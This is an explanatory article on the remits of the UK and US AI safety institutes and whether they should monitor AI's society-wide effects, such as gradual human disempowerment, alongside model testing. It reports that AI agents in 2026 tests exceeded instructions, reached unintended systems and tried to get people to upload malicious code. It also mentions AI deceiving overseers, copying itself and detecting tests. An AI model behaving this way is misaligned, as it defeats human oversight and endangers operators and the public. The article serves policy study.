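# Whether AI Safety Institutes Should Monitor AI's Effects on Society as Well as Test Models

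## AI safety institutes, model testing and the loss of human influence

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate them. The first ones date from late 2023. They test mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Some researchers also worry about slower harms that such tests would not catch, above all that people may lose influence over the economy, the state and public opinion as AI takes over more of the work. People disagree about whether the institutes should track those changes too or leave them to others.

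### Origins and powers

The model for AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a task force on the most advanced AI systems. That November it hosted the first major summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and turned the task force into a permanent AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In the declaration they signed at Bletchley, governments identified particular risk at the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024.

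*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as one type. Each is a government body with technical specialists, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Testing is their central activity. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, created in early 2024, which evaluates general-purpose models much as an institute does but also regulates the AI market across the EU. In November 2024, ten members, including Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose mission statement describes them as "technical organisations".

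An institute of the British kind cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, license the model's release or fine anyone. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute was "not a regulator", would bear no responsibility for release decisions and would not certify any system as safe. Pre-deployment access, a developer's permission to test a model before its public release, therefore depends on voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for those developers, but Rough (2026) found in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that the government had brought in no such law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November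 2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in British policy, along with the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity.

Araujo and colleagues think that lacking hard powers kept the early institutes small and quick and spared them political fights. It probably also helped with hiring, since researchers from industry could join a body that did little besides research. Government status gave the institutes some leverage, because a company that refused access might expect stricter measures later.

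### What a model test measures

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or will do when a determined user pushes it. In a typical evaluation published in 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

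A government can use that result to estimate how soon an ability that a few companies control will be available to everyone, but it cannot tell from the result how many people will use the ability, against whom, or how well their targets can defend themselves.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this limitation in general terms in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Drawing on safety engineering, they argued that when people and software interact freely, checking each component separately does not establish that the whole is safe. They distinguished three levels of evaluation. Capability evaluation covers the model alone, human interaction evaluation covers a person using the model, and systemic impact evaluation covers the society, economy or natural environment in which many people use it.

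Their example was misinformation. At the first level, testers can count how often a model produces false statements without involving anyone else. The second level requires experiments or field studies with people, because whether the statements mislead anyone depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. At the third level, researchers might measure public trust in the news, which depends on things far outside the model, such as whether a country has fact-checkers whom people believe. A model with a high error rate could do little damage in one country and a lot in another.

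Some effects exist only at the third level. If millions of writers take suggestions from the same few models, their work may become more alike even if each writes better than before. Other effects are present in each user but too small to detect there. Suppose that conversations with chatbots moved half a percent of an evenly divided electorate from one side to the other. An experiment would need more than 150,000 people in each of two groups to detect that shift reliably by the usual statistical standards, but among 40 million voters the shift would amount to 200,000 people.

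Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most tested the model alone, and few measured its effects on users or society. They attributed this partly to developers, who mainly reported capability tests when announcing new models. They also acknowledged that systemic effects are hard to assess, because societies are noisy and many things in them change at once.

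Others have since adopted the scheme. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on why the people who label training data disagree, uses the three layers to describe safety evaluation. Rough presents the wider idea to Parliament as one of the standard approaches to AI safety. AISI has itself worked on the second layer, with large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. The dispute about the institutes concerns the third layer, and one argument in particular has made it urgent.

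### How people could lose influence without a rogue machine

Structural disempowerment is a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human participation they relied on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call it gradual disempowerment and argue that it is an existential risk in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe involved machines suddenly seizing control, which their account does not require.

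The argument starts with why large institutions serve people. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions have also needed people to function. A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and a state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy and educated and to allow them some say, because they could otherwise withhold their work or consent. Even culture was constrained in this way, since a creed that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves was unlikely to last.

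Advanced AI removes the need for human participation. Once it does a job better or more cheaply than a person, an employer has good reason to switch, and competitors that don't switch fall behind. A ministry has similar reasons to let AI draft its rules, as does an audience that prefers AI-made songs to choose them. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, but together they leave people with fewer roles in production and fewer decisions to make.

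Losses in one domain make losses in the others more likely. People who no longer earn wages have little to withhold, so a government whose revenue comes from automated firms can more easily ignore them. That government may also have AI tools for shaping what its citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organize. And if AI produces most of what people read and watch, they may come to regard handing decisions to machines as normal, which speeds up the economic change that began the process.

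Humans could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend will not be enough to prevent this loss, which they think could be permanent and could even end in human extinction. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. If they are right, every model on the market could pass every evaluation while humans continued to lose influence.

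Some later work connects this large claim to the experience of individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday language model use, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams won because they were faster, but their output reflected human values less well than purely human work does, important work would drift away from what people want while humans were still nominally doing it.

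The main objection is that the argument, if it works, shows power becoming extremely concentrated in a few hands rather than humanity as a whole losing it. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, accepts that wages may vanish but points out that humans will still own capital. These owners will receive all income if AI systems earn no wages, and governments can tax anything the systems do earn. The owners will also decide what culture AI produces by choosing what to pay for. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and Davidson cannot see why they would let themselves be pushed aside when they have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He thinks that all of humanity would ordinarily lose out only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers did not intend. He guesses that universal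 disempowerment without misalignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership and office give people less power than they seem to. Property rights hold only as long as a state enforces them, and somebody who lives entirely on investments has no wage to fall back on if the state stops. Culture shapes what people want as well as catering to it, so whoever produces most of it can influence the customers who pay for it. Most important, an AI system that works for a ministry may serve the ministry's interests and not the minister's. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the monarch's name, though the monarch long ago lost any real say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. This example supports the defenders less than it appears to, because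 English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and deposition.

Defenders also argue that leaders might see the danger and still not change course. A leader could knowingly accept wealth and power now in return for leaving an AI system in charge later. Each leader who does this puts pressure on the others, because those who refuse may lose their position long before the AI system takes charge. Leaders could avoid this by cooperating, but they would have to agree on how to share the gains, and no division is obviously right.

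Davidson expects coordination to be easier than the other side does, because few people would need to agree, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach terms. Neither side has measurements to settle this. Davidson's view seems somewhat more plausible, though rivals have failed to cooperate under easier conditions. Even if he is right, society-wide effects are just as worth monitoring, because he finds the same dynamics "much more convincing" as an account of how most people lose influence while a small elite keeps it. His view does change what to monitor, because total human income could look healthy while this happened. The figures would have to show how income and influence are distributed.

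Davidson also finds it reassuring that a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it emerges, but this is true only if someone can see it emerging.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. In the gradual scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies, and Jedlička expects AI to provoke movements and countermovements, divergence between countries and abrupt reversals. The criticism is fair and makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but people resist only what they perceive. Jedlička stresses that they act on their interpretation of events, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. They would also interpret published figures on AI's effects, and a badly chosen figure could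 set off a panic or give false comfort.

### What monitoring would involve

Monitoring here means measuring the same things in the same way at regular intervals, publishing the results, and warning those who can act when a change is large enough to matter. The quantities measured are called indicators. The unemployment rate is a familiar one, but indicators of human influence are harder to identify.

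A one-off study, however good, cannot track change over time. A survey in 2026 might find that a third of civil servants let AI draft their advice to ministers, but without comparable figures from other years, nobody could tell whether the share was rising. Researchers also cannot collect a baseline after the change has happened. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models already tracks change, showing that the lag between them is shrinking, but monitoring society in the same way would need different data.

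Monitoring also differs from regulation. A monitor does not decide what a developer may release or which jobs an employer may automate, so a body without legal powers can do the work if it can get the data. In 2023 the UK government hoped that model evaluations would serve as an "early warning system" for some of the most serious risks. If institutes also monitored AI's effects on society, ministers, legislatures and regulators would still decide how to respond.

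The AI safety institutes could monitor AI's effects on society themselves, as they already have technical staff, a place inside government and working relations with the developers. Alternatively, they could stay small and concentrate on testing models, while bodies with broader responsibilities do the monitoring. A third option is to divide the work, with the institutes contributing their knowledge of AI systems and statistical offices or other public bodies measuring the effects on people.

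## The UK AI Security Institute's remit and its work on society

AISI is part of a government department, and no statute sets out its purpose. Ministers have defined its work in policy papers, announcements and statements to Parliament, which they can revise without passing a law. The institute draws up its own research plans within those limits. Some of its work has dealt with AI's effects on society from the beginning, but the subjects have changed several times.

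### The founding paper

In November 2023 the UK government gave the new institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The first function explicitly included assessing the systems' "societal impacts". The government expected early evaluations to cover these impacts, along with malicious use, weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of control. Under societal impacts it listed psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, bias, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions.

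The government expected some of this work to take place after a model's release, using data on how people used the model and reports of incidents. It suggested that the institute might find ways to measure the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society", and might collect and share data on where people were using AI. Both suggestions go beyond testing models, and the second is close to full monitoring.

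The paper also touched on the loss of human influence. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, warned that AI could change labor markets faster than any earlier technology and could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". The evaluation priorities included neither concern. The government used "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people could no longer restrain a particular AI system, perhaps because it deceived them or copied itself to other computers. This definition would not cover a ministry that handed most of its decisions to an obedient AI system.

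The founding paper is most naturally read as allowing the institute to monitor society without requiring it to. The government wrote that evaluations would "likely" cover the four subjects and that research projects "may" include measuring diffuse effects, but it did not commit the institute to publishing any figure regularly. It also told the institute to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. That instruction could support either side of the present dispute, because nobody was systematically measuring AI's diffuse effects in 2023, while official statisticians already measured employment and several other things that AI might change.

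The AI Security Institute has never been short of money by the standards of its field. The government put an initial £100 million into the task force that preceded it, and promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if it could show a continuing need. In June 2026 the institute reported that it had £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. To compete with industry for staff, it adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. Its top salary for research engineers in 2026 was £145,000, and the allowance made up almost half of that.

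### The renaming of February 2025

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary since the 2024 election, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The government said in its announcement that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

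Kyle justified the change by citing the government's duty to protect citizens and the economic growth he expected AI to bring once people could trust it. He also said that the institute's work would not change, but that is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which had named biased outputs and systemic discrimination as subjects for evaluation. The announcement also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which had never been among the institute's priorities.

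Kyle did not expressly drop effects on democracy or trust in institutions, but he spoke of protecting institutions and democratic values from people who would use AI against them. This changed the kind of problem the institute was looking for. His description covers a hostile state that floods an election with false videos, but it may not cover a gradual loss of influence, which no one need intend. If firms replace workers to cut costs and ministries automate casework to clear a backlog, a security body has no attacker to identify.

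No single body took over the subjects that the government set aside. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but that no one body coordinates them. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. In both cases, institutions use AI to exercise power over people who may not know about it.

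### The research agenda of May 2025

Less than three months after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which gave society a larger place than the new name suggested. The agenda covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute said it gave priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI made worse, and that a government-backed research body was well placed to reduce.

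Societal resilience covers risks that emerge as widely deployed AI interacts with economic and social structures. AISI called this "a new research activity for 2025", although the founding paper had proposed something similar 18 months earlier. One reason AISI gave for starting the work was that it did not know how critical sectors were using advanced AI, how fast they would adopt it, or how well British society would withstand the result. It planned to track AI use by businesses, organizations and individuals with numerical measures, supplemented by interviews, case studies and field observation. It would focus particularly on places where people encounter AI that they "cannot necessarily control or consent to".

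AISI hoped to use this evidence to model how several large risks were developing, including widespread overreliance on AI and labor market changes that threaten economic stability. It also mentioned markets or communications becoming unstable as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) interact, harm from unreliable answers, the embedding of AI in critical infrastructure, and the mass circulation of AI-generated content. Most of these risks belong to the systemic level that Weidinger and colleagues described.

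The sixth area, human influence, covers AI's influence over people. The name could mislead a reader concerned with structural disempowerment, which is about people's influence over institutions. The two are connected, because voters whom AI can steer have less real say even if they keep the vote. AISI warned that people who delegate decisions to AI might give it the means to steer them.

AISI's methods for studying AI's effects on society deal mostly with individuals. Its researchers run laboratory studies of open persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence that people do not notice. One study is a game in which a detective chats with a hidden player, either human or AI, who may be lying, and tries to work out the player's gender. AISI has also surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans. Most of the UK respondents wanted AI to disclose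 that it is not human and to avoid expressing emotions. A survey like this could become an indicator if AISI repeated it with the same questions.

### The Societal Resilience Team's plan

In the summer of 2025, the new team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its plans in *Navigating the uncharted*. AISI had asked it to monitor the deployment of the most advanced AI in different settings and provide the government with assessments of risk. An AI safety institute had therefore taken on society-wide monitoring as a stated job. The team began with four risks that current or near-term AI could produce, that might cause serious harm, and that it thought it could feasibly track and reduce.

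The first was critical overreliance. People who run energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications networks may come to depend on AI for critical decisions, and a fault in the AI could then cause an accident or a widespread failure. The danger would grow if operators also lost the skill to do the job themselves, because they couldn't spot a bad recommendation or manage without the system.

The second area was emotional dependence. Users can become attached to AI companions and other systems with human-like features, and open to manipulation by them. The team was especially concerned about young and vulnerable people. The third was fraud and crime, where AI lets criminals produce more convincing scams faster and in greater numbers.

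The last was instability in the financial system. If many trading agents treat a falling price as a reason to sell, each sale lowers the price further and prompts other agents to sell, until too few buyers are left. Every agent might have behaved sensibly when tested alone, so the team needed to know how many firms were using such agents and how similar the agents were, as well as how individual agents behaved.

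Beyond these four areas, the team wanted to monitor AI's impact on the labor market and on the information people receive, and its use in education, healthcare and justice. These were interests rather than priorities, although the labor market and the justice system are more central to the argument about human influence than fraud is.

The team set out four steps:

- **Mapping use.** Find out which sectors and groups use advanced AI and for which tasks, including uses that an employer has not approved or a developer did not foresee.
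- **Measuring vulnerability and impact.** Study who and what is most at risk, and how harm to individuals could spread into a wider crisis.
- **Building monitoring systems.** Develop ways to collect data, risk indicators, and methods of analysis to follow the risks as AI improves and spreads.
- **Testing solutions.** Try out technical safeguards and policies to see which of them work in practice.

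For overreliance in electricity supply, the team might first identify the control rooms that use AI and then examine which of them could maintain supply without it. Each quarter, it could measure the share of AI recommendations that operators reject. If the share fell towards zero, either the AI had become very good or the operators had stopped checking, and the team could find out which by planting some bad recommendations in an exercise. It could then try regular practice in manual operation as a remedy. The plan contains no worked example like this, and it does not specify any indicator, how often the team would publish, or the level at which it would warn ministers.

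The plan has most of what a monitoring program needs. It is less suited to tracking a loss of human influence, because the team treated dependence on AI as dangerous mainly when the AI fails or someone exploits it. If a system ran the grid without a fault for 20 years while people gradually gave up every decision about it, the risk of a breakdown would look low by the team's account of overreliance. By Kulveit and colleagues' account, people would have lost influence that they might be unable to recover. The same data could still serve both purposes, since a falling rejection rate would interest both groups. This is probably the best reason to think that AISI could extend the work without starting again.

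### The Societal Impacts team in 2026

A year later, AISI described its work on society differently. In a June 2026 job notice, *Research Engineer*, it advertised for staff to join a Societal Impacts team that studies serious risks from the deployment of advanced AI. The notice mentions four risk areas: criminal activity, damage to trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing, and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

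Fraud and crime remained from the 2025 plan, and emotional dependence appears to be covered under psychological wellbeing. Trust in information, previously among the team's wider interests, had become one of the main areas. Critical overreliance, financial instability and the labor market were missing. Their omission matters for the question of human influence because they made up most of what the earlier plan covered on how people and institutions come to depend on AI. Of the remaining areas, only trust in information clearly concerns society as a whole, while the others usually involve an identifiable victim or offender.

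A job notice is weak evidence of a changed mandate. AISI wrote this one to attract engineers and introduced the list of subjects with the word "include", so the list may be incomplete. It is also unclear from the notice how the Societal Impacts team relates to the Societal Resilience Team. It may be the same team renamed, or that team merged with the researchers on human influence. In the same month, AISI still listed societal resilience as a research area in its description of itself, including the question of how society could cope as critical sectors adopt AI. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, also covers societal resilience.

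Monitoring also remained part of the job. The team's typical projects include building datasets to track how many people are exposed to a risk and how severe it is, and a new engineer might write software to collect and analyze publicly available AI agents. The other examples were evaluations of models and products, and experiments in which people interact with AI. The notice suggests that by mid-2026 AISI was still collecting data on society, but was recruiting more for research on specific harms than for research on dependence.

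### Grants for outside research

AISI has also funded other researchers to study society. In April 2025 it announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each under its Systemic AI Safety program. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes the program as research to protect the infrastructure and social systems where people are deploying AI. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed more than 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI made the final choice.

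The projects differ widely in how much they concern society. Some are technical, such as a proposal from researchers at Imperial College London for running AI models on confidential data and a Leeds group's project on AI agents in telecommunications. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London received an award for work on how workplaces can counter risks from AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, received one for a study of AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents. Carl Macrae at Nottingham planned a process for investigating AI accidents and learning from them.

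A few awards dealt more directly with the loss of human influence. A team at Ulster University worked on the use of AI agents in judicial decisions, and the program also covered how automation affects operators' skills and the risks of local governments using AI to make decisions. In each case, the researchers could ask whether people still exercise judgment or merely approve what a machine produces.

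AISI expected useful results within 12 months, by about April 2026. The announcement came at the start of the work, so it shows what AISI wanted to know, not what the researchers found. AISI described the awards as seed funding, and even very good findings would not amount to monitoring unless someone repeated the measurements after the grants ended. The awards totalled at most £4 million, or about 6 percent of one year's budget. For comparison, AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million by February 2026, including contributions from partners.

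### What AISI has published

The institute's blog offers a rough way to see how its effort has been divided in practice. Between January 2025 and October 26, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 74 posts, of which 50 have a legible category label:

| AISI's label | Posts |
|---|---|
| Organisation | 18 |
| Red Team | 13 |
| Engineering | 6 |
| Human Influence | 4 |
| Control | 4 |
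| Chem-Bio | 2 |
| Analysis | 1 |
| Model Transparency | 1 |
| Safety Cases | 1 |

Posts labeled "Organisation" are mostly news about partnerships, funding and the institute itself. "Red Team" posts report attempts to break a model's safeguards or provoke it into bad behavior, and "Control" posts cover ways to supervise AI systems that might not be trustworthy. The label most closely related to AI's effects on society is "Human Influence", with 8 percent of the labeled posts. Two of its four posts report the large studies of political persuasion and of voters' use of chatbots. The other two are about model behavior, specifically whether models disclose that they are AI and whether they flatter users. The single "Analysis" post reports a pilot study of productivity at work.

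The labels understate the work on society, because the 24 other posts include the Societal Resilience Team's plan, a framework for testing whether models help with fraud, and a study of the tools that AI agents use. Eight of the 24 are about cybersecurity. Based on their titles and summaries, about 13 of the 74 posts concern the use of AI in society or its effects on people. This is a generous count that includes the grants, two partnerships with companies and AISI's approach to AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Only four of the 13 report measurements of people or of AI in actual use.

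Counting posts gives a short software announcement the same weight as a major experiment, so the proportion is a poor guide to money or staff time. The persuasion study probably took more work than most of the engineering posts combined. More tellingly, AISI has turned some of its cybersecurity tests into a series. It estimates the longest hacking task that leading models can complete reliably, measured by the time a person would need, and updates the estimate as new models appear. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. None of the blog summaries describes a similar, regularly updated measure of people's dependence on AI or their influence over institutions.

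### The government's priorities in late 2026

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made that statement on September 7, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly gone beyond their instructions. In tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, agents reached real computer systems that their operators had not meant them to, and some tried to get people to do things such as upload malicious code. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and began to tighten its test environments.

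In the same statement, Narayan said the government had set up AISI to understand the abilities of the most advanced AI and the risks they may pose, to help developers improve security before release, and to provide independent evidence for government policy. "Risks" could include risks to society, but Narayan did not mention the societal impacts that the founding paper had put among the first evaluation priorities.

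On October 12, the government said it would extend two pilot projects that had used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its computer systems, and would consider stronger protection for hospitals and utilities against AI that escapes human oversight (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, would work out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. AISI was also testing the newest models, less than three weeks after *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two developers would not give AISI access.

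Narayan called for a "whole-society approach to resilience", but the measures treated resilience as withstanding attacks and accidents, and did not revive the agenda of 2025. The government also wanted a way to identify and report near misses. This would be a form of monitoring, but incident reports capture only events that someone recognizes as having gone wrong. An office that lets AI draft more of its decisions every year may never have an incident to report. None of the measures asked AISI to track human influence over society.

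In its November 18 report, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said more about law than about the breadth of AISI's work. It identified ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. The gaps include missing powers over model access and dangerous activity, no mandatory incident reporting, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers. The committee praised AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about safety. Its case for legal powers therefore concerns developers' duties and model testing. None of the ten gaps is a lack of information about AI's effects on work, government or public opinion.

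The committee found that Britain had not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and it insisted that such decisions belong to the government, accountable to Parliament. This gap bears indirectly on monitoring, because a monitor of society would face the same problem. It could report that officials now accept 95 percent of an AI system's recommendations, but someone with political authority would have to decide whether that was too many. The report is the first in a series from a longer inquiry that covers the adoption of AI as well as its safety, so the committee may yet consider monitoring.

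AISI made its most prominent intervention on November 29, when its directors wrote to the prime minister about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read part of their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The directors believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) shows how far AI's use in research had grown at OpenAI, which valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice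 what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

This partly concerns people losing a role in production, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen across the economy. The directors' warning, as Burnham and the press quoted it, is about whether developers can control the resulting systems. In the quoted passages, the directors do not ask for a wider remit for AISI or propose measuring how much say people retain elsewhere.

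Burnham responded on November 30 that humans must always keep control of AI systems. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, the public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good.

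A country could satisfy the first three guardrails while most of its people lost influence, since obedient and well-inspected systems can also replace workers and officials. The fourth guardrail is broad enough to cover that outcome, but testing whether it held would require data on society. Burnham asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its help to companies and other countries in evaluating models, but he did not ask it to test the fourth guardrail. The government had also put another £500 million in the Budget towards testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say in that announcement how much AISI would receive.

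## The US center's remit from 2023 to 2026

The US counterpart of AISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The new name therefore doesn't mean that the center deals only with machines cleverer than people. NIST now writes "SI" instead of "AI" and has retitled a 2017 overview page *Super intelligence*.

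### The founding aims

The Biden administration announced the institute on November 1, 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. Its main job was to write guidelines, build benchmarks and test models for dangerous abilities. The White House also wanted it to give regulators technical guidance on algorithmic discrimination, privacy, transparency and the labeling of AI-generated content. Discrimination and privacy are social subjects, but the institute was to address them by advising on how to design and test systems. The British government suggested that same month that its own institute might measure AI's diffuse effects on society, but the US announcement included no similar proposal.

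In practice, the institute worked with developers. The Associated Press reported that under Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. NIST's list of the center's news from those years includes a joint pre-deployment test with AISI, a second draft of guidelines on misuse, and the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. None of these activities involved collecting data on a population.

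### The remit of June 2025 and its successor

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, gave the center new aims in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The center would be the industry's main point of contact in the government, with six tasks:

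- develop guidelines for AI security and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate AI abilities that may threaten national security;
- assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems;
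- coordinate evaluations with other federal bodies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies;
- resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

In its national security evaluations, the center was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The phrase "such as" would let a director add other risks, but "demonstrable" is a bigger obstacle to work on structural disempowerment. An evaluator can demonstrate in a laboratory that a model helps a novice break into a computer network, but a gradual loss of human influence becomes demonstrable only after somebody has measured it for years. Lutnick did not instruct the center to start measuring it.

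He also left out employment, public services, discrimination, elections and trust in institutions. Only discrimination was in the founding announcement, so the change removed less work on AI's effects on society than the political language around it might suggest.

The current remit, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as before in almost the same words. NIST changed "AI" to "SI" and replaced references to its Information Technology Laboratory, which runs other AI programs, with references to NIST staff in general. The second renaming therefore did not change how much the remit covers society-wide effects.

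### Tracking foreign AI

The center cannot do the third task by testing models. Tests can show how good Chinese models are and how easily an attacker could hijack them, but not how widely companies in Southeast Asia, for example, have adopted them. To measure adoption, the center needs to repeatedly collect download counts, surveys or records from cloud providers. This kind of population monitoring has been part of its remit since June 2025.

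The center has taken some steps in this direction. In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" among the center's focus areas, along with supporting the spread of AI through the American economy. The presentation also covered the center's research and data agreements with outside organizations, including the think tank RAND and the evaluation group METR. These agreements can provide proprietary data to help track the diffusion of AI. In principle, the center could also ask for data on how heavily American hospitals or state governments depend on AI.

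The center has also looked into one aspect of AI's influence on public opinion. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on whether leading Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and the center reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models advance the party's narratives. It examined the models but not their effect on readers. The British government had placed such influence under societal impacts in 2023, as manipulation and effects on democracy. The American government took up the subject because a foreign adversary might be behind the influence.

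The center's purpose, like its methods, therefore has little to do with structural disempowerment. It may count users when the number is relevant to competition or security, but it has no comparable task when American firms and agencies hand decisions to American systems that work as intended. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about this situation, which involves neither an adversary nor a security flaw.

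However, counting the agencies that use a model is easier than finding out whether officials still overrule it. For that, the center would need different evidence, such as the share of the model's recommendations that officials reject. Its work on foreign adoption gives little sign of how well it would collect such evidence.

### Monitoring deployed systems: NIST AI 800-4

In March 2026 the center published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). In it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) started from the limits of laboratory testing that Weidinger and colleagues had described. They added that a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and that some models can detect that they are being tested.

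Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies attended the workshops. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
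| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it provide consistent service? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

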